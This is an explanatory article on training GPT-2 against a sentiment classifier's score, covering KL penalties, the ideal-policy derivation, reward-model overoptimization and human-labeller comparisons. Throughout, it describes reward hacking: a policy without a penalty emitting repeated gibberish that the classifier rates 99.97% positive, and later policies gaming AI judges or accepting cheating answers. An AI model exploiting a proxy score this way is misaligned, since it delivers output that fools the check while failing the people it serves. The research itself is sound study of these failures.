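# Positive-sentiment classifiers as early language-model reward signals

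## How a sentiment score becomes a training reward

A sentiment classifier is a program that estimates how likely a text is to be positive rather than negative. Businesses use these classifiers for tasks such as sorting product reviews. In 2019, a team at the AI company OpenAI used one to train a language model, GPT-2, to write text that the classifier would score as positive. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) describes the experiment, the best-documented early case of training a language model to produce positive-sounding text.

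OpenAI's stated motive in *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) was to bring safety techniques closer to machines that talk with people, not to make anyone happier. Still, the experiment and its successors raise the question of whether training a model to produce more pleasant text must also improve anyone's welfare. Welfare means how well a life or an experience goes for the one who has it, which is close to the definition of well-being in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being*: what is ultimately good for a person, as opposed to merely useful. Nobody can measure that directly, but the pleasantness of a text is easy to score, so it is a tempting proxy, meaning a measurable quantity that training optimizes in place of what people want.

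To answer that for a particular system, one has to know which number the training raised and what held it back.

### What a language model computes

A language model assigns a probability to each token that could come next. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark, and GPT-2 has 50,257 of them. After the opening "The soup was", it might assign 4% to "cold" and 3% to "delicious" (invented figures), with the rest spread over the other tokens. To generate text, the computer draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. The text generated after the opening is called the continuation.

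The probability a language model assigns to a whole continuation is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditioned on all the text before it. For example, ten tokens with a probability of one half each give a continuation a probability of 1 in 1,024. Two models can assign different probabilities to the same continuation, and the penalty described below depends on the ratio between them.

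### From a labelled review to a score

*Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025), defines sentiment as the favourable or unfavourable stance a writer takes toward some object, such as a film, a product or a candidate. This definition does not cover welfare, meaning how well the writer or anyone else is doing.

A sentiment classifier is trained on reviews labeled positive or negative. In the simplest design, the program converts each review into numbers, multiplies each number by a weight and adds the results. Training adjusts the weights until positive reviews tend to get higher totals than negative ones.

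Jurafsky and Martin score a film review whose writer found the film hokey and the script second-rate but enjoyed it anyway. The review's three positive words add 2.5 each, and its two negative words subtract 5.0 each. The word "no" subtracts 1.2. Three pronouns like "I" and "you" add 0.5 each, the length of the text adds about 2.93, and a constant adds 0.1. The total is 0.833.

A total like this can be any number, positive or negative, so the classifier passes it through the sigmoid function to get a probability:

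σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

For z = 0.833 the result is 0.70, a 70% chance that the review is positive. Run backwards, the same function shows what the total meant all along. It is the log odds, the natural logarithm of the probability of "positive" divided by the probability of "negative". Some conversions:

| Log odds | Odds of "positive" | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 1 to 7.4 | 12% |
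| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| +2 | 7.4 to 1 | 88% |
| +4 | 55 to 1 | 98.2% |
| +8 | 2,981 to 1 | 99.97% |

The toy classifier also gives 2.0 points to any text with an exclamation mark. Adding one to the film review raises the probability of "positive" from 70% to about 94%, although the writer's opinion of the film hasn't changed. This has little effect on sorting reviews, since reviewers aren't trying to raise the score, but it matters a lot once a training process searches for whatever raises it.

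Larger classifiers are neural networks that learn their own features from the labelled texts, so nobody has to decide in advance how much an exclamation mark should count. They can still end in the same sigmoid. Ziegler and colleagues built one that does, and used the sigmoid's input, the log odds, as their score.

Because log odds have no upper limit, a text can keep earning more reward even when its probability of being positive is already close to 100%. Going from +4 to +8 doubles the score but adds less than two percentage points to a probability of about 98%. The reward rises as much as it would if a neutral text became one rated 98% likely to be positive. The team's models reached an average of roughly +8 when nothing kept their output close to ordinary language.

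### One step of reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains a model, called the policy, by scoring what it does. The reward is the number that training tries to raise. Here, the policy starts as an exact copy of the base model, the language model before any reinforcement learning, and diverges from it during training.

One step goes like this. The policy gets an opening, for instance a few lines from a novel, and samples a continuation. The classifier scores the text. The training program then computes which small changes to the policy's parameters would make that same continuation more probable, and applies them if the score was good or reverses them if it was poor. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on this family of methods, writes the update as a product of two parts:

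change in parameters ∝ Ψ × ∇ log π(y|x)

Here x is the opening, y is the continuation, and π(y|x) is the policy's probability of producing y after x. The gradient ∇ log π(y|x) is the direction in which y becomes more probable, and Ψ measures how good y was.

A continuation usually counts as "good" if it scores above average. Suppose four continuations of one opening score +3, +1, 0 and −2. Their mean is 0.5, so training makes the +3 text much more probable, the +1 text slightly more probable, and the other two less probable. Over many rounds, features that high-scoring texts share become more frequent. Training gives the policy no example answer to copy and no information about why a text scored well. If exclamation marks raise the score and the policy happens to produce some, it will learn to produce them more often.

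Researchers can also train a reward model instead of using a ready-made classifier. They collect human choices between texts, train a network to predict which text people would prefer, and use its output as the reward. The rest of the step stays the same.

To update the policy, Ziegler and colleagues used proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). PPO alternates between sampling a batch of outputs from the current policy and running several rounds of optimization on that batch. It removes any gain from moving an output's probability outside a set range around its old value, such as 20% either way, which keeps a single batch from changing the policy very much.

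### The KL penalty

PPO limits each update, but a great many small updates can still carry the policy a long way from anything a person would write. So the team changed the reward itself:

R(x,y) = r(x,y) − β log[π(y|x)/ρ(y|x)]

R is the reward that training raises, and r is the classifier's score. The fraction compares the probability of the continuation under the policy, π, with its probability under the base model, ρ. If the two probabilities are equal, the fraction is 1, its logarithm is 0 and nothing is deducted. The deduction grows as the policy favours text that the base model would rarely produce, and the coefficient β scales the deduction. Averaged over the policy's own samples, the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution differs from another. Computing it requires only a frozen copy of the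 base model alongside the policy.

Divergence calculated with natural logarithms is measured in nats, and each nat is a factor of e, about 2.72. At 10 nats, the team's setting for its sentiment task with human labellers, the policy's typical text is e^10, or roughly 22,000, times more likely under the policy than under the base model. Because the continuations were 24 tokens long, this is a factor of only about 1.5 per token, which a steady lean toward cheerful words would be enough to produce.

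In an invented example with β = 0.3, a continuation that scores +5 and diverges from the original model by 10 nats receives a reward of 5 − 3 = 2. A milder one that scores +3 and diverges by 2 nats receives 3 − 0.6 = 2.4, so training favors the milder text. With β = 0.1, the rewards are 4 and 2.8, so training favors the more positive text.

One can also work out where training would end if it ran perfectly. Rearranging the average of R turns it into a constant minus β times the divergence between the policy and one particular distribution, so the best possible policy is that distribution:

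π_opt(y|x) ∝ ρ(y|x) · e^(r(x,y)/β)

The formula multiplies the base model's probability for each continuation by a factor that grows with the score, then rescales the results to sum to one. With log odds as the score, the factor is the odds of "positive" raised to the power 1/β. A text scoring +2 gains a factor of 7.4 over a neutral one at β = 1, 55 at β = 0.5, and 2,981 at β = 0.25. Strings of nonsense have tiny probabilities under ρ, so at a moderate β no score the classifier can plausibly give will make them likely. At β = 0 this protection against nonsense is gone because the objective no longer refers to the base model, as *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out.

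Ziegler and colleagues used the penalty for several reasons. It preserves some variety in the output and keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the score is meaningful. In the sentiment task, it also helps define the goal, because the score covers only style and the team relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* either fixed β, the weight of the penalty on divergence from the original model, or used a controller to adjust it during training. The controller raises β when the measured divergence is above a target and lowers it when the divergence is below, by at most 2% at a time. The paper introduced this adjustment because runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different divergences, which made them hard to compare.

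The idea of using a KL term predates the experiment. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* traces it to optimal control theory, and the team credited earlier work on music and dialogue systems. According to Lambert, a KL term was still the most popular safeguard in training from human feedback as of 2026. But Lambert's *Lecture 10* (2026) notes that many recipes for reasoning models and software agents drop it, including those for GLM-5 and Kimi K3. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) lists several studies that got better performance without it. *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner* (2026), however, cautions that removing it is often unwise, because unconstrained optimization often ends in incoherent output.

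These positions conflict less than they seem to, because much of the work without a penalty rewards things that a program can check, such as the answer to a mathematics problem. Lambert considers such rewards much less prone than reward models to overoptimization, which means raising a proxy so far that what it stands for stops improving or gets worse. A sentiment score is a learned estimate with no correct answer to check it against, so it seems to need the penalty.

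### Why sentiment came first

Labels are normally the expensive part of training a classifier, but online reviews already come with star ratings from shoppers, which can serve as sentiment labels. Several of these projects used an Amazon collection of more than 82 million reviews written between 1996 and 2014. Sentiment is also a simple two-way distinction, and a sentiment classifier can score any number of continuations without a person rating each one.

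There was a further reason to expect it to work. Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained a network on those 82 million reviews with a single task, predicting the next byte of text (roughly, the next character). Nobody told it which reviews were favourable. When they examined its 4,096 internal units, they found one whose value followed the sentiment of the review as the text went by. A simple cutoff on that unit sorted film reviews into positive and negative with 92.30% accuracy, against 92.88% for all 4,096 units together. (This shows that the one unit was enough, which is a different thing from showing that the others carried no sentiment.)

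In *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017), a post for general readers, OpenAI's researchers said they were very surprised. They reported that the network needed only 11 labelled examples to match an established system trained on 6,920, and 232 to match the best system then available.

The unit also influenced what the network wrote. When Radford and colleagues held it at its positive extreme, the network wrote reviews along the lines of "Best hammock ever!", and at the negative extreme it wrote mostly complaints. So a language model trained on reviews already had something like sentiment inside it. Ziegler and colleagues, who included Radford, cited the finding as a possible reason why their own style tasks needed so little human data.

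The 2017 model did less well on Yelp reviews, which mostly concern businesses. Its accuracy levelled off after about ten labelled examples, and with the full dataset it finished slightly behind a simple method that counts short phrases. Radford and colleagues suspected that a model trained on product reviews had not learned what matters in a restaurant, such as hospitality and atmosphere. OpenAI also reported that the model performed worse the less a text resembled a review. The 2019 team used its classifier to score passages from novels, which resemble product reviews even less than restaurant reviews do.

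## GPT-2 trained on a review classifier's score, 2019

Ziegler and colleagues called this experiment the "mock sentiment" task because a sentiment classifier took the place of the people whose preferences they wanted to learn. The classifier had six layers and used the Transformer design, as GPT-2 does. They trained it on a sample of Amazon reviews with equal numbers of positive and negative ones. The balance matters because most shoppers leave favourable reviews, and a classifier trained on the raw mix would lean towards "positive".

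The policy was the smallest version of GPT-2, with 124 million parameters. GPT-2 had learned from web pages, so the team first fine-tuned it on BookCorpus, a large collection of novels, to get a base model that writes fiction. They also set the sampling temperature to 0.7, which moves probability from unlikely tokens to likely ones and makes the text more coherent.

Each training episode started with an excerpt of 32 to 64 tokens from a novel. The policy added 24 tokens, and the classifier scored the excerpt and continuation together as one review. The reward was the classifier's log odds. A run lasted 2 million episodes in batches of 1,024, or just under 2,000 rounds of writing and updating, and generated about 48 million tokens.

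### Why a classifier stood in for people

When people supply the labels, nobody knows the true reward. If the trained model performs poorly, it is hard to tell whether the cause is the labels, the reward model or the reinforcement learning. With a classifier, the team could compute the exact score of any text, so they could run the training in two ways and compare the results.

In the direct version, PPO used the classifier's score as the reward. In the indirect version, the score stayed hidden. The program took four continuations of the same excerpt, recorded only which one the classifier scored highest, and trained a reward model on those choices, just as it would on a person's. The reward model gives each continuation a number, and the numbers imply a probability that the labeller picks continuation b:

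P(b) = e^(r(x,y_b)) / Σ_i e^(r(x,y_i))

If the reward model scores four continuations 2, 1, 0 and 0, the implied probability that the labeller picks the first is 61%. Training adjusts the model to raise the probability of the continuations the labeller picked. A choice among four carries at most two bits of information, and it doesn't show how much better the chosen continuation was.

Ziegler and colleagues trained a reward model on choices without showing it the classifier's scores. With 20,000 to 60,000 choices, the policy's average classifier score came close to what direct optimization achieved. They averaged results over five random seeds and adjusted β to hold the divergence from the base model near 8 nats, so neither policy could score higher just by drifting further. Early in training, the policy trained with the reward model sometimes improved faster than the one trained directly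 on the classifier's score.

Using 60,000 queries required less data than direct optimization, but the reduction is smaller when counted in texts, because each query contained four. The queries covered 240,000 texts, about an eighth as many as the 2 million scores used in direct optimization. The mock labeller also always chose the text with the highest score, and no person is that consistent, so the figure is not an estimate of how much human labelling would be needed.

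### The best possible policy

A known reward has another advantage: the team could estimate how well perfect training would have done. The ideal policy, whose formula appeared earlier, follows from a few lines of algebra. For a given excerpt x, training tries to maximize the average score minus the penalty:

J(π) = Σ_y π(y|x) · [r(x,y) − β log(π(y|x)/ρ(y|x))]

Since r is the same thing as β log e^(r/β), the score can move inside the logarithm:

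J(π) = −β Σ_y π(y|x) · log[π(y|x) / (ρ(y|x) · e^(r(x,y)/β))]

The expression under π(y|x) is nearly a probability distribution, except that it doesn't sum to one. Call its sum over all continuations Z(x). Dividing by Z(x) gives a proper distribution:

π_opt(y|x) = ρ(y|x) · e^(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

Putting this back into the previous line leaves

J(π) = β log Z(x) − β KL(π, π_opt)

The policy has no effect on β log Z(x). A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. So J is highest only when π equals π_opt. Nobody can compute π_opt exactly, because Z(x) is a sum over all of the roughly 10^113 possible strings of 24 tokens.

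A world with only two continuations shows how the trade-off works. Suppose the base model writes a neutral sentence 90% of the time, with a score of 0, and a cheerful one 10% of the time, with a score of +2. The ideal policies for different values of β are then:

| β | Share of cheerful text | Average score | Divergence from base model (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 10% | 0.20 | 0 |
| 1 | 45% | 0.90 | 0.41 |
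| 0.5 | 86% | 1.72 | 1.58 |
| 0.25 | 99.7% | 1.99 | 2.28 |

The score rises more slowly as the policy moves further from the base model. The first 0.41 nats of divergence raise the average score by 0.70, while the last 0.70 nats raise it by only 0.27. In general, the slope of the best attainable score against divergence is β. Ideal training moves the policy away from the base model until another nat would raise the score by less than β points.

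Ziegler and colleagues plotted this curve for the real task. They drew many continuations from the base model and weighted each by e^(r/β), which approximates π_opt without any training. N equally weighted samples can't represent a distribution more than log N nats from the one they were drawn from, so reaching 10 nats takes at least 22,000 samples per excerpt, and 20 nats would take about 485 million. The estimated curve therefore stops at moderate divergences, while the PPO runs continue to larger ones, with higher scores and, as the team noted, less natural text.

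Where PPO could be compared with the ideal policy, its policies scored noticeably lower at the same KL divergence from the base model after 2 million episodes. Much longer training closed most of the gap. Policies with the same divergence can therefore score differently, because training can make a policy's text less like the base model's without making it more positive.

A third continuation in the toy world could be a string of nonsense that scores +8 and has a probability of e^(−200) under the base model, about the probability of 24 tokens that each have a 1 in 4,000 chance. At β = 0.25, its score multiplies that probability by e^32, giving e^(−168) before rescaling, so the policy will never write it. The nonsense becomes more likely than the cheerful sentence only when β falls to about 0.03. Below that, it quickly gets nearly all the probability, because lowering β gives the score more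 weight relative to the base model's probability.

### The run without a penalty

The team also trained a policy with no KL penalty. One test excerpt describes a woman's love for a man who "had given her so much". The base model continued it with a phrase about being unable to give something back. The trained policy continued it with "! These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!"

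It wrote exactly the same thing after an excerpt in which someone teases a visitor about a dress, and after one in which a speaker wonders whether a man was really on an aircraft that exploded. This policy's average score reached about +8.0, or 99.97% positive.

Researchers often add an entropy bonus, a reward for spreading probability over many outputs, to test for problems such as a policy getting stuck on one high-scoring string. Ziegler and colleagues tried one with a target of 30 nats. The output became more varied but stayed just as meaningless, with fragments such as "Love this ride instantly tightly" and repeated uses of the name Liam. It also scored about +8.0.

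An entropy of 30 nats is equivalent to choosing evenly among e^30 strings, or about ten trillion. If the policy came anywhere near its target, the classifier gives near-perfect scores to trillions of nonsense strings, and the first run settled on one of them.

A short identity in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) helps to explain why the entropy bonus was not enough. Writing H(π) for the entropy of the policy,

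−KL(π, ρ) = H(π) + Σ_y π(y|x) log ρ(y|x)

The KL penalty is therefore an entropy bonus plus a bonus for text to which the base model, ρ, assigns high probability. The run with the entropy bonus had only the H(π) term, so its objective left out ρ, the only component that had learned the patterns of English.

The classifier couldn't make up for this. Its training data had no label for "not a review" or "not language". It was trained only to separate good reviews from bad ones, so its score for a string no customer would write was an arbitrary result of the learned weights. Words like "easily", "instantly" and "love" probably raise the score in ordinary reviews, and the policy learned to include as many as would fit. It is harder to guess why "Liam" appears.

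The classifier's score of 99.97% for the nonsense was the probability that the text was positive rather than negative, assuming it was a review. The score therefore doesn't show that the nonsense was happy.

The failed runs also support the team's three reasons for using the penalty. Without it, the policy wrote the same string for every excerpt, moved to text for which the score was meaningless, and ignored the topic. Adding an entropy bonus fixed only the first problem.

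A later experiment shows how easy it is to miss such a failure when the reward is the only measurement. In *Exploring RL-based LLM Training for Formal Language Tasks with Programmed Rewards*, Padula and Soemers (2024) used sentiment training to check their software before moving on to arithmetic and board games. They had GPT-2 complete film reviews and replaced the usual neural classifier with VADER, a rule-based program that rates text from −1 to 1. Scores rose steadily for GPT-2 and a 410-million-parameter Pythia model, but a 13-billion-parameter Llama model made no significant progress.

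When Padula and Soemers removed the KL penalty from the sentiment task, training went faster and ended at a higher reward, but they said they could not rule out a loss in language quality. They were right to be cautious, since removing a constraint should raise the score whether or not the text is any good. VADER's upper limit of 1 doesn't prevent this, because nonsense can still reach the maximum, as it nearly did on the probability scale in 2019.

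### Overoptimization as a measured effect

Detecting when a proxy diverges from its target requires a second measurement that training doesn't optimize. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, got one by extending the idea of a mock labeller. They treated the score of a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the "gold" model, as the truth. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. They held back a tenth of these for testing and used the rest to train smaller proxy models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. Then they optimized a language model against a proxy and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

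Gao and colleagues found that as the proxy score kept climbing, the gold score rose at first, levelled off, and then fell. This happened both with reinforcement learning and with best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, without training the policy.

They also fitted formulas to the gold score. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and let a and b be constants fitted separately for each method. Then

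best-of-n: R(d) = d · (a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d · (a − b·log d)

In both formulas, a describes the early gain and b describes how quickly it wears off. The best stopping point, where the slope is zero, is d = a/(2b) for best-of-n and d = e^(a/b − 1) for reinforcement learning. If the formulas hold that far out, all the improvement is gone at four times the best divergence under best-of-n and about 7.4 times under reinforcement learning.

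These are empirical fits, and the reinforcement learning formula can't be right near zero, where its slope is infinite. But Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats).

Larger proxies and more data made the decline milder. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies barely did better than chance. A larger policy gained less from the optimization because it was better to begin with, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence.

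Their explanation for the decline fits the gibberish of 2019. If a proxy were just the true score plus well-behaved random noise, optimizing it would still raise the true score, though by less than hoped, so such noise can't explain a decline. They thought the true score fell mainly because optimization led the policy to produce text unlike anything in the proxy's training data. They give the example of a proxy trained on data where longer answers are usually better, which keeps rewarding length past the point where it helps.

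The result on KL penalties was less expected. Gao and colleagues used no penalty in most of their runs. When they added one and varied its strength, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point. A stronger penalty made the policy settle earlier on the same curve, so its effect was about the same as stopping training early. It also allowed a higher proxy score at a given divergence, but with no measurable gain in the gold score. They warned that this finding might be sensitive to their training settings.

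The 2022 measurements call into question the idea that a penalty leads the policy to better text than it would produce at some point in training without one. They don't contradict the sentiment experiment, because stopping early would presumably have avoided the gibberish too, at least for a while.

The gold model was trained on human choices and can be wrong about what people want. Gao and colleagues pointed out that their set-up leaves this error out. The mock sentiment task also leaves it out, because the classifier's score was correct by definition. The nonsense counts as a failure only because its readers knew that the goal was positive English.

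### When a KL penalty fails to protect

The penalty did keep nonsense out of the sentiment runs, but it let through something milder. In one excerpt, a character called Ailia looks up at another called Gunnar and rises to her feet as calmly as she can. A policy trained on the classifier continued: "I love this. I love this whole room. I'm going to enjoy it." This is good English, and it sounds like a hotel review. (In 77% of contexts, labellers preferred the text of a model trained on human choices.)

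The formula for the ideal policy shows why a penalty can't prevent this kind of error. *GARDO* (2025), a paper on image generators, notes that when two outputs are equally probable under the base model, their relative probability after training depends only on the proxy. If a gushing sentence and a truly happy one start out equally probable and the classifier scores the gushing one higher, training makes the gushing one more likely, even if every reader would prefer the other. The penalty filters out text the base model would hardly ever write, but the classifier's score determines which plausible sentences become more likely.

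*How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) works out an intermediate case, where bad outputs are rare but not absurdly so. A base model produces bad outputs with a small probability ε. Bad outputs have a true score of −1 and good ones 0, but the automatic judge mistakenly gives bad outputs a positive score γ. With ε = 0.001 and γ = 1, someone who checks the judge on 100 ordinary outputs has about a 90% chance of seeing no bad ones, and would then conclude that the judge is accurate. In the notation used here, training multiplies the odds of a bad output by e^(γ/β), so most outputs are bad once β drops below about 0.14.

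Dandapanthula and colleagues propose that experts label outputs an optimized model might come to favour, instead of typical outputs of the base model, and that developers use those labels to correct the judge before training on it. In their experiments on clinical notes and on flattery, this reduced the exploitation of the judge's errors, while the same correction based on typical outputs did not.

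The size of reward errors matters as well as their frequency. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that a KL penalty can fail completely when the errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values become rare more slowly than any exponential. Suppose that under the base model the error exceeds t with probability 1/t². A policy that produces an error of 100,000 once in 10,000 outputs, and otherwise behaves normally, raises its average reward by about 10 while diverging from the base model by only about 0.001 nats. Despite the higher reward, the policy is no more useful than before, because nearly all its text is unchanged.

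With a light-tailed error, this trick requires too much divergence. If the error exceeds t with probability e^(−t), raising the average by 10 this way requires a divergence of about 10 nats, however rare the extreme outputs are. Kwa and colleagues also proved that if the error is light-tailed and independent of the true value, and the true value has no upper limit, results keep improving as the penalty is weakened.

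Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models and found that their scores mostly looked light-tailed. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high rewards. Using the best of these 1% of the time would have added over 13 nats of KL divergence from the base model and raised the average reward by less than 0.03. The 2019 gibberish seems similar, since its score was high but its probability under the base model must have been tiny. The independence assumption is less secure, and Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that it probably fails in practice.

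The 2019 team adjusted β to hold the KL divergence at a target. Kwa and colleagues suspect, based on a toy model, that under this approach a policy gains most by making its rare exploits more extreme and letting the quality of its ordinary outputs decline. The fluent sentiment samples don't support this, although there is no reason to expect them to if the classifier's errors are light-tailed.

A bounded or light-tailed reward rules out this particular failure. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025), for example, describes replacing the raw score with the estimated probability that a person would prefer the response to a reference response. The equivalent for sentiment would be to use the classifier's probability instead of its log odds, so that raising the log odds from +4 to +8 would add almost nothing to the reward.

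Results with current models are mixed on how much the KL penalty helps. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) found that with an ordinary reward model, a policy trained with the penalty did much better than one trained without it, but that the penalty was unnecessary after the reward model was retrained to score unfamiliar responses cautiously. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports that a KL penalty worked fairly well, but that penalizing large gradients during training usually worked better, especially when the reward model was weak.

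In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained language models to imitate a larger model's grading of responses from 0 to 9, then used these judges as the reward. Among judges that graded without reasoning first, the largest agreed closely with the larger model on ordinary responses. Most policies trained on these judges eventually got the top grade from them, while their grades from the larger model fell. Adding a KL penalty did not prevent this.

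These findings can all be true, because a penalty helps when the exploitable text lies far from what the base model writes, and helps less when a policy can produce such text with little penalty or when training goes on long enough. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the penalty a last-resort hedge, which limits the damage from a bad proxy without fixing the proxy. That description seems to fit the sentiment experiment, where the penalty made the text readable but left the classifier no better at judging fiction.

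The KL penalty also has a drawback: it keeps the policy close to the base model's behavior, including its flaws. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) describes a controlled experiment with a checker that accepted some cheating answers along with correct ones. In a setting where training was already suppressing the cheating, raising β to 0.3 undid that benefit and cut accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%. Too weak a penalty is also a problem. According to *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), maximizing average reward itself pushes a policy towards a few outputs, and a KL penalty counteracts this without removing the cause, so it needs careful tuning. A later sentiment-trained model collapsed onto one topic while still writing fluent English.

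How far, then, should a policy be allowed to move? Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, tie the answer to the amount of preference data. In their model, the true improvement grows roughly as

√(min(log M, K))

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and K is the divergence allowed, in nats. Once K passes log M, further movement can bring no more real improvement, because the data don't contain the information to guide it. More data helps, but slowly. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(log M) by only 40%.

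Aouad and colleagues tested the part of the law about data with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and the predicted curve fitted well. They selected or reweighted existing responses, much as the 2019 team did to estimate the ideal policy, and have not yet tested the law with human labels or reinforcement learning.

For the mock sentiment task, the rule gives a limit of about 10 nats for 20,000 queries and 11 for 60,000, somewhat above the 8 nats that Ziegler and colleagues allowed. The agreement may be partly luck, because the law describes how the useful divergence grows but doesn't fix its exact value. The law also gives a lower limit when comparisons on one excerpt provide little information about another.

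## Human labellers in place of the classifier

In the second half of the experiment, Ziegler and colleagues replaced the classifier with human labellers hired through Scale AI, a data-labelling company. They also switched to a larger GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. Each labeller read an excerpt from a novel and four possible continuations, then picked the most "positive and happy" continuation.

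### What the labellers had to judge

Labellers had to consider the moods of all the characters, the narrator's mood, and the mood implied by the events and descriptions. Sexually explicit or otherwise offensive content counted as strongly negative, and labellers were not to choose it even if it expressed a positive attitude.

The labellers had a different target from the classifier's. A product review has one writer with one opinion, whereas the people in a scene can feel very differently from one another. If a thief is delighted with a stolen ring and its owner is in tears, the instructions don't specify how to weigh one mood against the other. The team also gave labellers about 50 comparisons that it had labelled itself, so these examples helped define the task alongside the written rules.

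An earlier version asked labellers to rate continuations from 1 to 10, which can carry more information than a choice. But two good labellers often used the scale differently, and their scores drifted as the model's text changed. If most scores were 7s and 8s, a careless labeller could also pass the quality checks with a simple strategy. Asking labellers to choose between continuations avoids these problems, and offering four instead of two provides more information for the time a labeller spends reading the excerpt.

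### Training on 5,000 choices

The reward model started as a copy of the base model, with a new output layer that produces a single number. Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023), which reproduces the experiment's code, explains that the network reads the excerpt and the continuation together and that the reward is its output at the last token. Training minimized this loss:

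loss(r) = −E[ log( e^(r(x,y_b)) / Σ_i e^(r(x,y_i)) ) ]

Here y_b is the continuation the labeller picked, and the fraction is the same probability formula the team had used with the mock labeller. (The paper's printed version leaves out the minus sign, but training has to raise this probability, so the sign belongs there.)

In the earlier example, the four continuations have scores of 2, 1, 0 and 0. If the labeller picks the first, the loss is 0.49. If the labeller picks the third, the loss is 2.49, and training will change the scores much more. A model that gives all four the same score has a loss of 1.39 whichever one the labeller picks. Since the loss depends only on differences between scores, the team set the scale separately, so the base model's continuations had an average reward of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

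The main model used 5,000 choices, all between continuations from the base model. The reward model trained on them once in batches of eight, for 625 updates. Each choice carried at most two bits of information, so the labellers supplied at most 10,000 bits, or 1.25 kilobytes.

PPO then trained the policy as before, with a target divergence of 10 nats. The team wanted continuations that ended like sentences, so any without a full stop between the 16th and 24th tokens got a fixed reward of −1.

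Hugging Face got learning curves nearly identical to those of OpenAI's program on this task. Part of the original data had been lost or corrupted, so the reproduction used similar datasets. The match supports the training procedure but doesn't show whether people liked the resulting text.

### How often labellers preferred the result

To compare two models, Ziegler and colleagues took 1,024 excerpts from the test set and generated two continuations from each model. Three labellers picked the best of the four, and the model that most of them favoured won the excerpt.

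| Opponent | Wins for the model trained on 5,000 choices | Wins for the opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 88% | 12% |
| Model trained on the review classifier | 77% | 23% |
| Model trained on 20,000 choices | 48% | 52% |
| Model trained on 5,000 choices, collected during training | 50% | 50% |

The paper's introduction gives 86% for the first comparison, but OpenAI's announcement gives 88% for sentiment and 86% for a parallel task that rewarded vivid physical description. The figure in the introduction is probably from the description task.

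A majority vote makes a preference look stronger than it is among individual labellers. If all excerpts were alike and the labellers voted independently, a 77% win rate would mean that a single labeller favoured the human-trained model about 69% of the time, and the 88% result would mean about 78%.

Quadrupling the data from 5,000 to 20,000 comparisons made no clear difference. With 1,024 excerpts, sampling error alone is about 1.6 percentage points, so 48% is hard to tell from an even split. The team left out error bars because it had no estimate of the largest source of variation, chance differences between training runs. The scaling rule of Aouad and colleagues would also predict a small gain, since the extra data raises √(log M) by only about 8%. The paper is not fully consistent about the minimum number of comparisons needed. According to its results section, performance got worse only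 below 5,000, but according to its conclusion, 2,500 were enough for sentiment.

For the model in the last row, the team used online collection. Labellers kept judging the policy's latest output, and the program retrained the reward model 19 times, which kept its training data close to the policy's current text. Online collection helped on a summarization task but not on sentiment, perhaps because at 10 nats the policy's sentences were still ordinary enough for the original reward model to score sensibly.

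### Product reviews and smiling characters

The paper includes nine continuations from each model, three for each of three randomly chosen excerpts. In one excerpt, a character called Quinn complains that a man has no backbone, then starts a story about Paul Gibson, the chairman of a local board. Two of the classifier-trained model's continuations resemble what a customer might write about a book. One praises how Gibson handled the board and calls it "a great story", and the other praises the story warmly and recommends reading it again.

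The model trained on human choices instead describes Gibson as intelligent and a true gentleman, with a great smile and a great family. This is closer to what the labellers had to look for, because the positive sentiment is now about someone in the story, but it doesn't fit Quinn's scornful tone much better.

In another excerpt, three people walk into a police station to get help for some terrified villagers. In all three continuations from the human-trained model, a policeman smiles at them, and in one his eyes twinkle as he listens. Of the classifier-trained model's continuations, one includes a friendly smile, one has detectives making introductions, and one includes a report of a kidnapping. The kidnapping continuation moves the plot along best, but it is not very happy.

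A smile appears in seven of the human-trained model's nine continuations, two of the classifier-trained model's, and none of the base model's. Nine samples are too few for a reliable rate, but the difference is large and easy to explain. A smile shows a character's mood in one word and fits almost any scene. Amazon reviews seldom mention anyone smiling, so the classifier was less likely to score smiles highly.

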